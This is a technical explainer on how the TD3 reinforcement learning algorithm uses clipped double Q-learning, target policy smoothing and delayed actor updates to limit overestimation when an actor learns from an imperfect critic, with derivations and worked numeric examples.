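# Clipped double Q-learning and target policy smoothing: how TD3 limits an actor's exploitation of critic errors

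## How an actor learns from a critic, and why critic errors matter

Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient (TD3) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which means it learns by trial and error to collect reward. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced it in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* for tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the torque on each joint of a simulated robot. TD3 is an actor-critic method that trains one neural network, the actor, to choose actions, and others, the critics, to estimate how much reward those actions will bring.

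The actor learns by shifting its actions in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. If the critic overestimates an action's value, the actor moves towards that action. This is called critic exploitation, a term that describes how training changes the actor's weights and does not imply that the actor has goals.

The two best-known parts of TD3, clipped double Q-learning and target policy smoothing, both change the target value that the critics are trained to predict. Critic errors enter this target and spread from it to other value estimates.

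### States, actions and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, which for a walking robot might list the position and speed of every joint. The agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ and returns a reward $r$, a single number. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is its rule for picking actions. A deterministic policy maps each state to exactly one action, $a = \pi(s)$. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) states the agent's aim as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

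Most algorithms weight early rewards more heavily than late ones. The return from time $t$ is the discounted sum

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to a return of 100.

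The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-function could compare actions without trying them. In practice, it has to learn an estimate. In deep reinforcement learning, this estimate is a neural network $Q_\theta(s,a)$ with weights $\theta$, called the critic.

The training data come from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ from which the algorithm draws random batches. Consecutive steps of an episode are very similar, so drawing at random makes the transitions in a batch less alike. The buffer also lets the algorithm reuse old transitions, including those from earlier versions of the policy.

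### The bootstrapped target

The obvious way to train a critic is to play out an episode, add up the discounted rewards and adjust the network towards the total. This requires waiting for the episode to end, and the total describes only the policy that played it. Most critics learn from single transitions instead, by using a simple property of the return: $R_t = r_t + \gamma R_{t+1}$. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation,

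$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s', \pi(s')) \,\right].$$

The value of an action now equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of what the policy does next. The true $Q^\pi$ on the right-hand side is unknown, so the algorithm puts the critic's own estimate in its place:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_\theta(s', \pi(s')).$$

Training reduces the squared difference between $Q_\theta(s,a)$ and this bootstrapped target $y$. Only $r$ is observed, and the rest of $y$ is an estimate. When $\gamma$ is near 1, the estimate usually makes up most of $y$, so an error at $s'$ passes almost undiminished into the critic's value for $s$, and then into its values for the states before $s$.

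The buffer records the action that the agent took in $s$, but the target uses $\pi(s')$, the action the current policy would take in $s'$. The agent may never have tried that action there, in which case the target depends on the critic's extrapolation from nearby data.

Training can also diverge because every update to $\theta$ changes the target $y$. To reduce this problem, the algorithm computes $y$ from target networks, which are slowly changing copies of the trained networks. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which DeepMind built to play Atari video games, refreshed its copy every 10,000 steps. Later algorithms for continuous control instead blend in the new weights a little at a time, $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta'$, with $\tau$ much smaller than 1. TD3 sets $\tau$ to 0.005, so the copy needs about 140 updates to move halfway to a changed network.

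### How a maximum turns random error into overestimation

The oldest account of critic error concerns Q-learning, which dates from a 1989 doctoral thesis by Christopher Watkins. Q-learning suits problems with a short list of possible actions. It has no separate actor. The policy is simply to take the action with the highest estimate, and the target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

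Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this maximum is biased even when the estimates are not. Suppose five actions in a state are all truly worth 0, and the estimate of each carries an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Any single estimate is right on average. The largest of the five is negative only if all five errors are negative, which happens once in 32 times. Its expected value is

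$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 5\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^4\,dx \approx 1.16,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The target credits the state with 1.16 that does not exist. Thrun and Schwartz worked with errors spread uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, for which the expected maximum over $n$ equally good actions is exactly $\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$. With five actions and the same standard deviation of 1, their formula gives 1.15, so the shape of the error distribution hardly matters here.

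The size of the bias depends on how close the actions are in value. If the gap between the best action and the second best is too large for the errors to reverse their order, the maximum always selects the best action and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected the problem to be worst in fine-grained movement, where many actions are about equally good. Robot control is one such task.

Bootstrapping then compounds the error. If every state offers five equally good actions and fresh errors of the same size arise at each step, the inflation $b$ settles where $b = \gamma(b + 1.16)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 115, even though every true value is 0. Real errors are less regular and less independent, but Thrun and Schwartz did see runaway values. In a simulated navigation task with a maximum reward of 1, one of their networks often learned values too high by 10 or more.

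The errors need not be independent for this argument to hold. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a lower bound on the overestimate that applies whatever the source of the errors. If $m$ actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero with mean square $C$, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For five actions and $C = 1$, this minimum is 0.5, which occurs when four estimates are 0.5 too high and the fifth is 2 too low.

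If a critic overestimates every state and action by the same amount, the ranking of actions stays the same, and so does the policy. Overestimating some states and actions more than others does harm because it can make the critic rank actions wrongly, and bootstrapping carries these errors back to earlier states.

### Two estimates instead of one

Q-learning uses the same numbers to select the best action and to say how good it is, so an action that wins through a lucky error keeps the lucky error as its value. van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, separated the two steps. The algorithm keeps two Q-functions, A and B, and each new transition updates one of them at random. An update to A uses A to select the best next action and B to evaluate it:

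$$y_A = r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s', \operatorname{argmax}_{a'} Q_A(s', a')\big).$$

An update to B swaps the roles. Because A and B learn from different transitions, B's error on the action A selects is unrelated to the error that led A to select it. In the five-action example, the expected estimate falls from 1.16 to 0, the correct value.

Van Hasselt used roulette to illustrate Q-learning's overestimation. The player can choose among 170 bets, each of which loses about 5 cents per dollar on average, or stop playing for a payoff of zero. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning with one standard learning-rate schedule estimated the value of every losing bet at more than 22 dollars. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner.

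The double estimate is also biased when actions differ in value. Suppose two actions have true values of 0.5 and 0, again with standard normal errors. The single maximum averages about 0.85, which is too high. The double estimate averages about 0.32, which is too low, because A selects the worse action 36% of the time and B's estimate of that action averages its true value of 0. Van Hasselt proved that the average of the double estimate never exceeds the true maximum, and falls below it whenever A might select an inferior action.

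Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver adapted double Q-learning to neural networks in 2015 as Double DQN. It selects the next action with the trained network and evaluates that action with DQN's existing target network, which avoids training a second network. The rest of the target and all other settings match DQN's, so comparing the two isolates the effect of this change. DQN overestimated action values in all 49 Atari games tested. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. On Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores dropped when its value estimates began to rise sharply. Double DQN did worse than DQN on Centipede, where the score fell from 63% to 21%.

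A target network is a delayed copy of the trained network, so the two share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, ran Double DQN, which uses a target network to evaluate actions, on 57 Atari games and found overestimation in all but one. Their own algorithm trains two Q-functions on separate batches of data, each using the other as its evaluator. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and scored better in 47, although its two Q-functions still shared most of one network. Fully separating them often made the estimates too low and shrank the overall advantage over Double DQN from 31% to 23%. Giving each separate network its own replay buffer lowered the estimates further and hurt scores substantially, so in these experiments the least overestimation did not go with the best play.

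### Following the slope of the critic

Q-learning finds the highest-valued action by comparing every possible action, which cannot be done for a robot arm because its actions are continuous. Even if each joint of a seven-joint arm had only three settings, there would be $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible actions, and finer settings would quickly increase that number. Searching the continuous space for the action the critic values most would be too slow to do at every training step.

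The alternative is to train an actor. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, showed how to improve a deterministic policy $\pi_\phi$, a network with weights $\phi$, without any search over actions. Their result, the deterministic policy gradient, gives the direction in which to change $\phi$ so that the expected return $J$ rises:

$$\nabla_\phi J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\, \nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\; \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s) \,\right].$$

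The first factor is the slope of the Q-function at the actor's current action, which shows which small change to the action would raise the expected return. The second factor shows how the actor's weights must change to produce that change in action. The update is the product of the two, averaged over the states the policy visits. The theorem is exact for the true $Q^\pi$, but Silver and colleagues warned that with a learned critic in its place, the update may not point in a direction that raises the expected return. They described a restricted class of critics that preserves the true gradient. The large neural networks that later algorithms use have no such guarantee.

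Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined this gradient with the machinery of DQN. The result is Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), the algorithm that TD3 repairs. Each training step of DDPG runs as follows:

1. The agent takes the actor's action plus some random noise, so that it explores, and stores the transition in the replay buffer.
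2. From a random batch of transitions, the algorithm computes the targets $y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\theta'}(s', \pi_{\phi'}(s'))$, using target copies of both the critic and the actor.
3. The critic moves towards these targets.
4. The actor moves up the critic's slope, averaged over the states in the batch.
5. Both target networks move a small fraction $\tau$ towards the trained ones.

DDPG learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks, including balancing, grasping and running, with one set of hyperparameters. Lillicrap and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates with the returns the policy earned, and found the estimates accurate on simple tasks but worse on hard ones. Researchers still use DDPG. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) presents it as a practical method for continuous actions, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*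 (2025) lists overestimation among its weaknesses.

### False peaks and the feedback loop

Q-learning's overestimation bias can carry over to DDPG, even though DDPG's target contains no maximum, because the actor update approximates one. Each step moves the actor's action towards higher critic scores, so after many steps the action is near a local maximum of the critic. The update uses only the critic's slope, which doesn't show whether a peak is real or caused by critic error.

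A small example shows what this means. Let the action be a single number between −1 and 1, with true value $-a^2$, so that the best action is 0. Suppose the critic is correct except for a narrow bump of height 2 centred on $a = 0.8$:

$$Q_\theta(a) = -a^2 + 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-0.8)^2}{2 \cdot 0.1^2}\right).$$

An actor that starts at 0.3 is barely affected by the bump and moves down to 0, the correct action. An actor that starts at 0.7 climbs the bump and stops at about 0.79, where the critic's estimate is 1.37 but the true value is −0.63. Any start above roughly 0.52 ends in the same place. An explicit maximum over all actions would select the false peak regardless of where the actor started. The actor reaches that peak only from nearby starting points, so it is partly protected from distant errors but not from local ones.

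Critic errors mislead the actor directly when they vary from one action to the next. Adding 10 to the critic's score for every action in this state would not change the slope, so it would not affect the actor.

The critic's error spreads to earlier states. Once the target networks have caught up, every transition into this state receives a target containing $0.99 \times 1.37$ where it should contain $0.99 \times (-0.63)$, an excess of about 2. The critic learns inflated values for the actions that lead there, the actor shifts towards those actions, and their inflated values enter the targets of still earlier states. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop between actor and critic, and they prove under stated assumptions that the actor's update produces overestimation. Experience can correct the error, since an agent that acts near the false peak collects the low reward and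 later updates can lower the score. But this takes time, and the reward is only one term of the target, which may also be inflated.

An experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, supports the idea that the loop needs both the actor and the critic. They trained critics with fast target networks, slow target networks, and none. When they held the policy fixed, the value estimates settled similarly in every case, though they fluctuated more without a target network. When the policy learned from the critic during training, the estimates diverged unless the target networks changed slowly. The experiment covers only one task and one set of networks, but the contrast is hard to explain by noise in the critic's training, because that noise was also present under the fixed policy.

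TD3 keeps DDPG's structure and makes three changes: it uses the lower of two critics' estimates in the target, adds noise to the next action there, and updates the actor less often. If these changes raise scores, the reason could be that the actor no longer reaches false peaks in the critic's estimates, or only that the targets have become less noisy for reasons unrelated to the actor. Correcting overestimation can also leave the critic's estimates too low, as double Q-learning had already shown. Fujimoto and colleagues accepted that taking the lower of two estimates may do this, but judged underestimation far preferable to overestimation. Does TD3 systematically underestimate values, and if so, how does that affect the actor?

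## The three changes TD3 makes, step by step

TD3 trains an actor $\pi_\phi$ and two critics, $Q_{\theta_1}$ and $Q_{\theta_2}$, and keeps a target copy of each, marked with a prime. This gives it six networks, compared with four in DDPG. The two critics have the same architecture but start from different random weights.

### One pass through the algorithm

Fujimoto and colleagues run these steps once for every step the agent takes in the environment:

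1. The agent takes the actor's action plus some random exploration noise and stores the transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a random batch of 100 transitions from the buffer.
3. For each transition, the target actor picks an action for $s'$, and the algorithm adds a small random amount to it.
4. Both target critics score this noisy action, and the lower score goes into the target $y$.
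5. Both trained critics move towards the same $y$.
6. On every second pass, the actor moves up the slope of the first critic, and all the target networks move 0.5% of the way towards the trained ones.

Step 3 is target policy smoothing, step 4 is clipped double Q-learning (CDQ), and the waiting in step 6 is the delayed policy update. Without the added noise, the second critic and the waiting, the list describes DDPG.

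The agent acts at random at the start of training so that the first data do not depend on the actor's initial weights. It does this for 10,000 steps on HalfCheetah and Ant, two of the simulated robots, and for 1,000 steps on the other tasks.

### The target formula

Steps 3 and 4 together give the full target:

$$\tilde a = \mathrm{clip}\big(\pi_{\phi'}(s') + \epsilon,\; a_{\min},\; a_{\max}\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma),\, -c,\, c\big),$$

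$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}(s', \tilde a).$$

TD3 draws the noise $\epsilon$ separately for each component of the action from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.2$. The inner clip in the formula limits the noise to between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, which keeps the noisy action close to the original one. At these settings it changes only about one draw in 80. The outer clip keeps the result within the range of actions the robot can perform. If actions run from $-1$ to 1 and the target actor picks 0.95, noise of 0.15 would give 1.10, and the clip returns 1. Without the outer clip, the target would contain the critics' scores for impossible actions, which no data could correct. When the target actor already outputs 1, positive noise has no effect, so the smoothing is one-sided at the edge of the range.

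The smoothing noise is separate from the exploration noise in step 1, which changes the actions the agent takes and the buffer stores. Smoothing noise never reaches the environment and changes only the target value the critics train towards.

Fujimoto and colleagues added target policy smoothing because a deterministic actor can overfit to narrow peaks in the critic. Similar actions should have similar values, so they wanted each target to reflect the average value of a small region around the chosen action. Calculating that average exactly would take a lot of computation, so TD3 draws one noise sample per transition instead. The averaging happens over many batches, because a transition gets fresh noise each time it is sampled from the buffer.

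If the episode ended because the agent failed, for example because the robot fell over, the target is just $y = r$, since no further reward is possible. If the episode ended only because time ran out, the target keeps its second term, since the agent could have continued.

| Setting | Value in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the smoothing noise, $\sigma$ | 0.2 |
| Limit on the smoothing noise, $c$ | 0.5 |
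| Critic updates per actor update, $d$ | 2 |
| Target network rate, $\tau$ | 0.005 |
| Discount factor, $\gamma$ | 0.99 |
| Standard deviation of the exploration noise | 0.1 |
| Learning rate of actor and critics | 0.001 |
| Batch size | 100 |

Engineers still use much of this method. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a study of an underwater vehicle that tracks pipelines, uses a target of the same form and keeps the noise clip at 0.5 and the policy delay at 2. Other settings, such as batch size, have changed a lot. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid robots in simulation with batches of 32,768 transitions.

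### One transition with numbers

Suppose the buffer returns a transition with reward 1, and the target actor picks the action 0.30 for the next state. The noise draw is $-0.15$, so the target critics score the action 0.15. The first gives 52 and the second 47. The target is

$$y = 1 + 0.99 \times \min(52, 47) = 1 + 46.53 = 47.53.$$

DDPG would have used a single critic to score the unperturbed action, 0.30. If the first critic scores that action at 55, DDPG's target is $1 + 0.99 \times 55 = 55.45$, which is 7.92 higher than TD3's. Moving the action from 0.30 to 0.15 lowers the first critic's score by 3, which accounts for 2.97 of the difference. Taking the lower of the two critics' scores accounts for the other 4.95.

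Both trained critics now move towards 47.53. If their current estimates for the recorded action $a$ are 50 and 46, the update lowers the first and raises the second. Taking the minimum lowers the target on average, by an amount that depends on how much the critics' estimates differ, but an individual estimate can still rise.

None of this shows which critic is right. If the true value of the noisy action is 53, the single critic's score of 52 is nearly correct, and taking the minimum makes the target worse.

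### Why neither form of double Q-learning was enough

Copying Double DQN would have been the simplest repair. For an actor-critic method, that means letting the trained actor select the next action and the target critic evaluate it:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\theta'}(s', \pi_\phi(s')).$$

The only difference from DDPG's target is that $\pi_\phi$ replaces $\pi_{\phi'}$. Fujimoto and colleagues called this variant DDQN-AC and found that it overestimated about as much as DDPG. The policy in an actor-critic method changes slowly, so the current and target networks stay too similar to give independent value estimates. With $\tau = 0.005$, a target network's weights lag the current network's by only about 200 target updates on average, much less than in DQN.

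They then went back to the original double Q-learning, with two separately trained estimates. This variant, DQ-AC, has two actors and two critics. Each actor climbs its own critic, and each critic's target uses the other critic's score:

$$y_1 = r + \gamma\, Q_{\theta'_2}(s', \pi_{\phi_1}(s')), \qquad y_2 = r + \gamma\, Q_{\theta'_1}(s', \pi_{\phi_2}(s')).$$

The first actor has moved towards actions whose values the first critic overestimates. The second critic played no part in choosing those actions, so its estimates of their values should be less biased. Using these estimates in the first critic's targets reduced overestimation but did not remove it. The two critics learn from the same buffer, and each one's estimates enter the other's targets, so their errors are not independent. In some states the second critic's estimate for the first actor's action is even higher than the first critic's.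 The first critic's estimate is probably already too high in these states, so the crossed target makes the overestimation worse.

CDQ uses the second critic's score in the target unless the first critic's score is lower, which is the same as taking the minimum of the two. If the first critic gives 52 and the second gives 47, the crossed target and CDQ both use 47. If the scores are 52 and 60, the crossed target uses 60 and CDQ uses 52. The minimum therefore cannot add overestimation beyond that of a target using the first critic alone, but it can underestimate.

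To save computation, Fujimoto and colleagues then dropped the second actor. TD3's single actor is trained to maximise the first critic's estimate, and both critics train towards the same target. Sharing a target weakens the independence that double Q-learning relied on, because the critics now learn from the same batches and targets, and only their initial weights make them differ. When both critics overestimate an action's value, the minimum of their estimates is also too high.

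### Why the actor waits

The case for delayed updates starts from the error that every critic update leaves behind. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the target still exceeds the critic's estimate after an update, so that $Q_\theta(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q_\theta(s',a')] - \delta$. Substituting the same equation for the next state, and then for the state after that, gives

$$Q_\theta(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\,(r_i - \delta_i)\right].$$

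The critic's estimate is the expected return minus the discounted sum of all later errors, so small errors of the same sign add up. If the estimate is 0.1 above its target at every step of a long episode with $\gamma = 0.99$, it will be about 10 too high.

An actor that learns from such a critic makes the problem worse. In the Hopper experiment, value estimates with fast target networks diverged only when the policy was learning too. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the critic's error should shrink before the actor uses the critic. Delaying actor updates also makes the actor less likely to exploit the same errors repeatedly, because the critic changes more between updates. They also noted that convergence proofs for actor-critic methods with linear critics often require the critic to learn on a faster timescale than the actor. OpenAI's guide to the algorithm, *Twin Delayed DDPG*, adds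 that every actor update changes the next actions in the targets, so fewer actor updates keep the targets steadier.

In practice, TD3 updates the actor after every two critic updates, which is far too few for a neural network's error to settle. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a larger $d$ to reduce accumulating errors more, but they trained the critics only once per environment step to keep the comparison with other algorithms fair. At that rate, a large $d$ would give the actor too few updates to learn well. With $d = 2$, the actor gets about 500,000 updates in a run of a million steps.

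The delay also slows the target networks, because they update only when the actor does. With $d = 2$, they take about 280 critic updates, instead of 140, to move halfway to a changed network. Removing the delay therefore speeds up both the actor and the targets.

More recent work supports the concern about inaccurate critics better than it supports TD3's specific choice of two critic updates per actor update. In *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 33,000 experiments on a simulated pump controller for a water treatment plant. Their task has no sequence of states and so no bootstrapping, which isolates the effect of an actor learning from an imperfect critic. They found that critic inaccuracy was a major reason why some training runs succeeded and others failed, and that larger critic networks made results more consistent. They also warned that frequent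 actor updates could amplify the errors of a poor critic. Their algorithm trained the critic until its error on a batch fell below a threshold, which is closer to the original argument for delaying actor updates than a fixed delay is. With critics trained this way, extra actor updates helped policies that draw actions from a beta distribution, which stays within fixed limits, but made results less consistent for policies that draw them from a normal distribution.

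Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Policy Exploitation in Online Reinforcement Learning with Instant Retrospect Action*, argue that delaying the actor's updates with $d = 2$ leaves it too slow to use what the critic has learned, so they return to $d = 1$. Their algorithm scored 36.9% higher than TD3 on average across a set of simulated robot tasks. But it also adds a training signal for the critics and pulls the actor towards the best-scored of the nearby actions it has already tried. Because that pull also restrains the actor, the result is weak evidence against delaying an actor that has no such restraint.

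### The actor climbs the first critic alone

Descriptions of TD3 often say that it uses the lower of two critics, without saying where. The minimum appears only in the target. The actor's update is

$$\nabla_\phi J(\phi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \nabla_a Q_{\theta_1}(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\; \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s),$$

where $N$ is the batch size. The second critic is missing from this formula, and apart from the delay, the update is the same as DDPG's. The minimum protects the actor only indirectly, by changing what the first critic learns.

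Suppose the first critic has the false peak near 0.8 from the previous section, and the second critic is exactly right. An actor that starts at 0.7 follows only the first critic's slope, so it still climbs to about 0.79, where the first critic's score is 1.37 and the second's is $-0.63$. Once the target networks have caught up, the targets for earlier states use $-0.63$, so the inflated value no longer spreads to those states, but the actor stays on the false peak.

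The actor leaves these actions only after experience of the low reward has brought down the first critic's estimate there. Taking the minimum also helps here, because the targets for these actions are less likely to include overestimated later values that would offset the low reward. If the actor had climbed the minimum of the two critics from the start, it would have followed the true values, $-a^2$, and moved to 0, the correct action.

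One argument for updating the actor with only the first critic is that the second critic then keeps some of the independence on which double Q-learning depends. An actor trained to maximize the minimum of the two critics would adapt to the errors of both. Fujimoto and colleagues, however, justified their single actor only by the computation it saves, and did not compare it with one trained to maximize the minimum.

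With this arrangement, the gap between the two critics can grow dramatically and make learning unstable, according to *GRAC* (2020), which proposes a different way of combining two critics. *GRAC* attributes this to the actor repeatedly choosing the actions that the first critic rates highest. The shared target pulls the critics' estimates together on actions in the buffer, but the buffer may not yet contain the actor's newest actions.

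### Soft Actor-Critic takes the minimum in both places

*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced the algorithm of that name (SAC) at about the same time as TD3. Its actor is stochastic, meaning it outputs a probability distribution and draws an action from it. The training objective rewards the actor for both return and entropy, a measure of how spread out that distribution is. The version of SAC that Fujimoto and colleagues compared with TD3 did not include clipped double Q-learning (CDQ). A later version added it, with credit to them.

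SAC's actor does use the minimum. The algorithm takes the lower of two critics when it computes the values that enter the target, and again in the gradient that trains the actor. Leaving out constants, the actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\phi}\Big[\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta_i}(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy term. An error that raises only one critic's score cannot create a false peak for this actor unless the other critic's score is also too high. In the example above, it would feel no pull towards 0.8.

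The original algorithm had a separate network for the value of a state, and the minimum reached the critics' targets through it. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) dropped that network as unnecessary and put the minimum directly into the target:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}(s', a') - \alpha \log \pi_\phi(a' \mid s')\Big), \qquad a' \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid s').$$

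SAC samples the next action $a'$ from the actor's distribution, so it gets some of the effect of target policy smoothing without adding noise. TD3's noise has a fixed standard deviation of 0.2 before clipping, while SAC learns how widely to spread its actions, and the spread can differ from state to state.

Both SAC papers report that two critics made training significantly faster than one, especially on harder tasks. Adding the second critic changes both the target and the actor's update, so this comparison does not show how much each use of the minimum contributes.

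Later variants of TD3 turn the minimum into one point on a scale. For any two scores,

$$\min(Q_1, Q_2) = \frac{Q_1 + Q_2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,|Q_1 - Q_2|,$$

so replacing the factor $\tfrac{1}{2}$ in front of $|Q_1 - Q_2|$ with an adjustable coefficient makes the amount of pessimism a setting. A coefficient of 0.5 gives the minimum and 0 gives the average. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) applies this penalty in the critic's target and in the actor's loss. The description there treats the minimum as part of TD3's original actor loss too, although that loss contains only the first critic. The coefficients listed for its TD3 training are 0 in both places, which means no pessimism at all. With the scores of 52 and 47 from the worked transition, the average is 49.5 and the target rises from 47.53 to about 50.0. Seo and colleagues likewise recommend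 tuning the use of the minimum separately for each task.

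## What the mathematics says about taking the lower of two critics

TD3 takes the lower of its two critics' estimates because the actor's update tends to produce overestimation, which Fujimoto and colleagues prove for a single small step. Taking the minimum lowers the estimates, and we can calculate by how much with elementary probability if we know the spread and correlation of the critics' errors. Nobody knows them exactly for a real critic, so the formulas below give only directions and rough sizes.

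### One small step on an imperfect critic

Fujimoto and colleagues compare two updates that start from the same actor weights $\phi$. One follows the learned critic $Q_\theta$, and the other follows the true Q-function $Q^\pi$, which no algorithm has:

$$\phi_{\text{approx}} = \phi + \frac{\alpha}{Z_1}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s)\,\nabla_a Q_\theta(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\big], \qquad \phi_{\text{true}} = \phi + \frac{\alpha}{Z_2}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s)\,\nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\big].$$

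Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ rescale each gradient to length 1. Both updates therefore move the weights by the same distance, though perhaps in different directions. The resulting actors are $\pi_{\text{approx}}$ and $\pi_{\text{true}}$. The proof links them in three steps:

1. A gradient points in the direction of fastest increase. If $\alpha$ is small enough, no other step of the same length raises the critic's score more, so the critic scores $\pi_{\text{approx}}$ at least as highly as $\pi_{\text{true}}$.
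2. For the same reason, the true value of $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is at least as high as the true value of $\pi_{\text{approx}}$.
3. By assumption, the critic's average score for $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is not below its true value.

Together, these steps give a chain:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_\theta(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[Q_\theta(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))\big].$$

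The two ends of the chain are the result: the critic overestimates the actor that followed it, or at best scores it correctly.

The critic with a false peak near 0.8 illustrates the proof. Suppose the actor's only weight is the action itself, currently 0.70, and the step length is 0.01. The critic's slope there is +10.7 and the true slope is −1.4, so $\pi_{\text{approx}}$ moves to 0.71 and $\pi_{\text{true}}$ to 0.69. The critic overestimates the value by 1.09 at 0.69, which satisfies the assumption, and by 1.33 at 0.71.

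The argument depends mostly on the third step. If the same critic scored every action 3 lower, its slopes would not change and the actor would take the same wrong step to 0.71, but the critic's estimate there would be 1.67 too low. An actor can therefore exploit a critic's errors even while the critic underestimates the action it chooses. Taking the minimum can also push a critic below the true value, and the theorem then no longer applies. The theorem explains why DDPG overestimates, but it cannot establish whether TD3 does.

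The proof also leaves open how large the overestimation is. For small steps, the difference between the critic's error at $\pi_{\text{approx}}$ and its error at $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is approximately

$$\alpha\,\big(\|g\| + \|h\|\big)\,(1 - \cos\omega),$$

where $g$ and $h$ are the gradients of the critic's average score and of the true average value with respect to the actor's weights, and $\omega$ is the angle between them. In the example, the gradients point in opposite directions, so the formula gives $0.01 \times (10.7 + 1.4) \times 2 = 0.24$, which matches the gap between 1.33 and 1.09. If the critic's gradient points the right way, the step adds nothing, however wrong the critic's scores are. The amount also shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that one update may add very little, and they rest their concern on the feedback loop that repeats it.

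The paper's supplement covers gradients without the rescaling, under the stronger assumption that the critic is exactly right on average along the first stretch of the path towards $\phi_{\text{true}}$. To first order, the overestimate is then $\alpha\|g-h\|^2$, so doubling the error in the critic's slope quadruples the overestimate. In both versions, $Q^\pi$ is the value of taking the new action once and following the old actor afterwards. The theorem therefore describes one update, and it takes the critic as given.

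### The minimum as an average minus a penalty

The previous section wrote the minimum of two scores as their average minus half the distance between them. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, point out that this half-distance is the standard deviation of the two scores:

$$\min(Q_1,Q_2) = \mu_Q - \sigma_Q, \qquad \mu_Q = \frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2}, \qquad \sigma_Q = \frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}.$$

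Scores of 52 and 47 each lie 2.5 from their average, so their population standard deviation is 2.5. The sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by one instead of two, is 3.54.

The identity explains why later work describes the minimum as pessimism. Many algorithms use the average of the critics' scores minus $\beta$ standard deviations as their target, and *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) notes that $\beta = 1$ gives the minimum. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead multiplies $\beta$ by the full distance between the scores, as the previous section did, so its $\beta = 0.5$ is equivalent to $\beta = 1$ in the standard deviation form.

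Ciosek and colleagues interpret the minimum as an approximate lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that subtracts an allowance for uncertainty. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to learning from a fixed dataset, likewise treats half the distance between the two critics' estimates as a rough measure of uncertainty.

The half-distance between the two critics' estimates is a very rough measure because it comes from only two numbers. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the half-distance averages $0.56s$, but one time in ten it is below $0.09s$. It also does not reflect errors the critics share. If both critics are 20 too high, they agree, and the penalty is zero.

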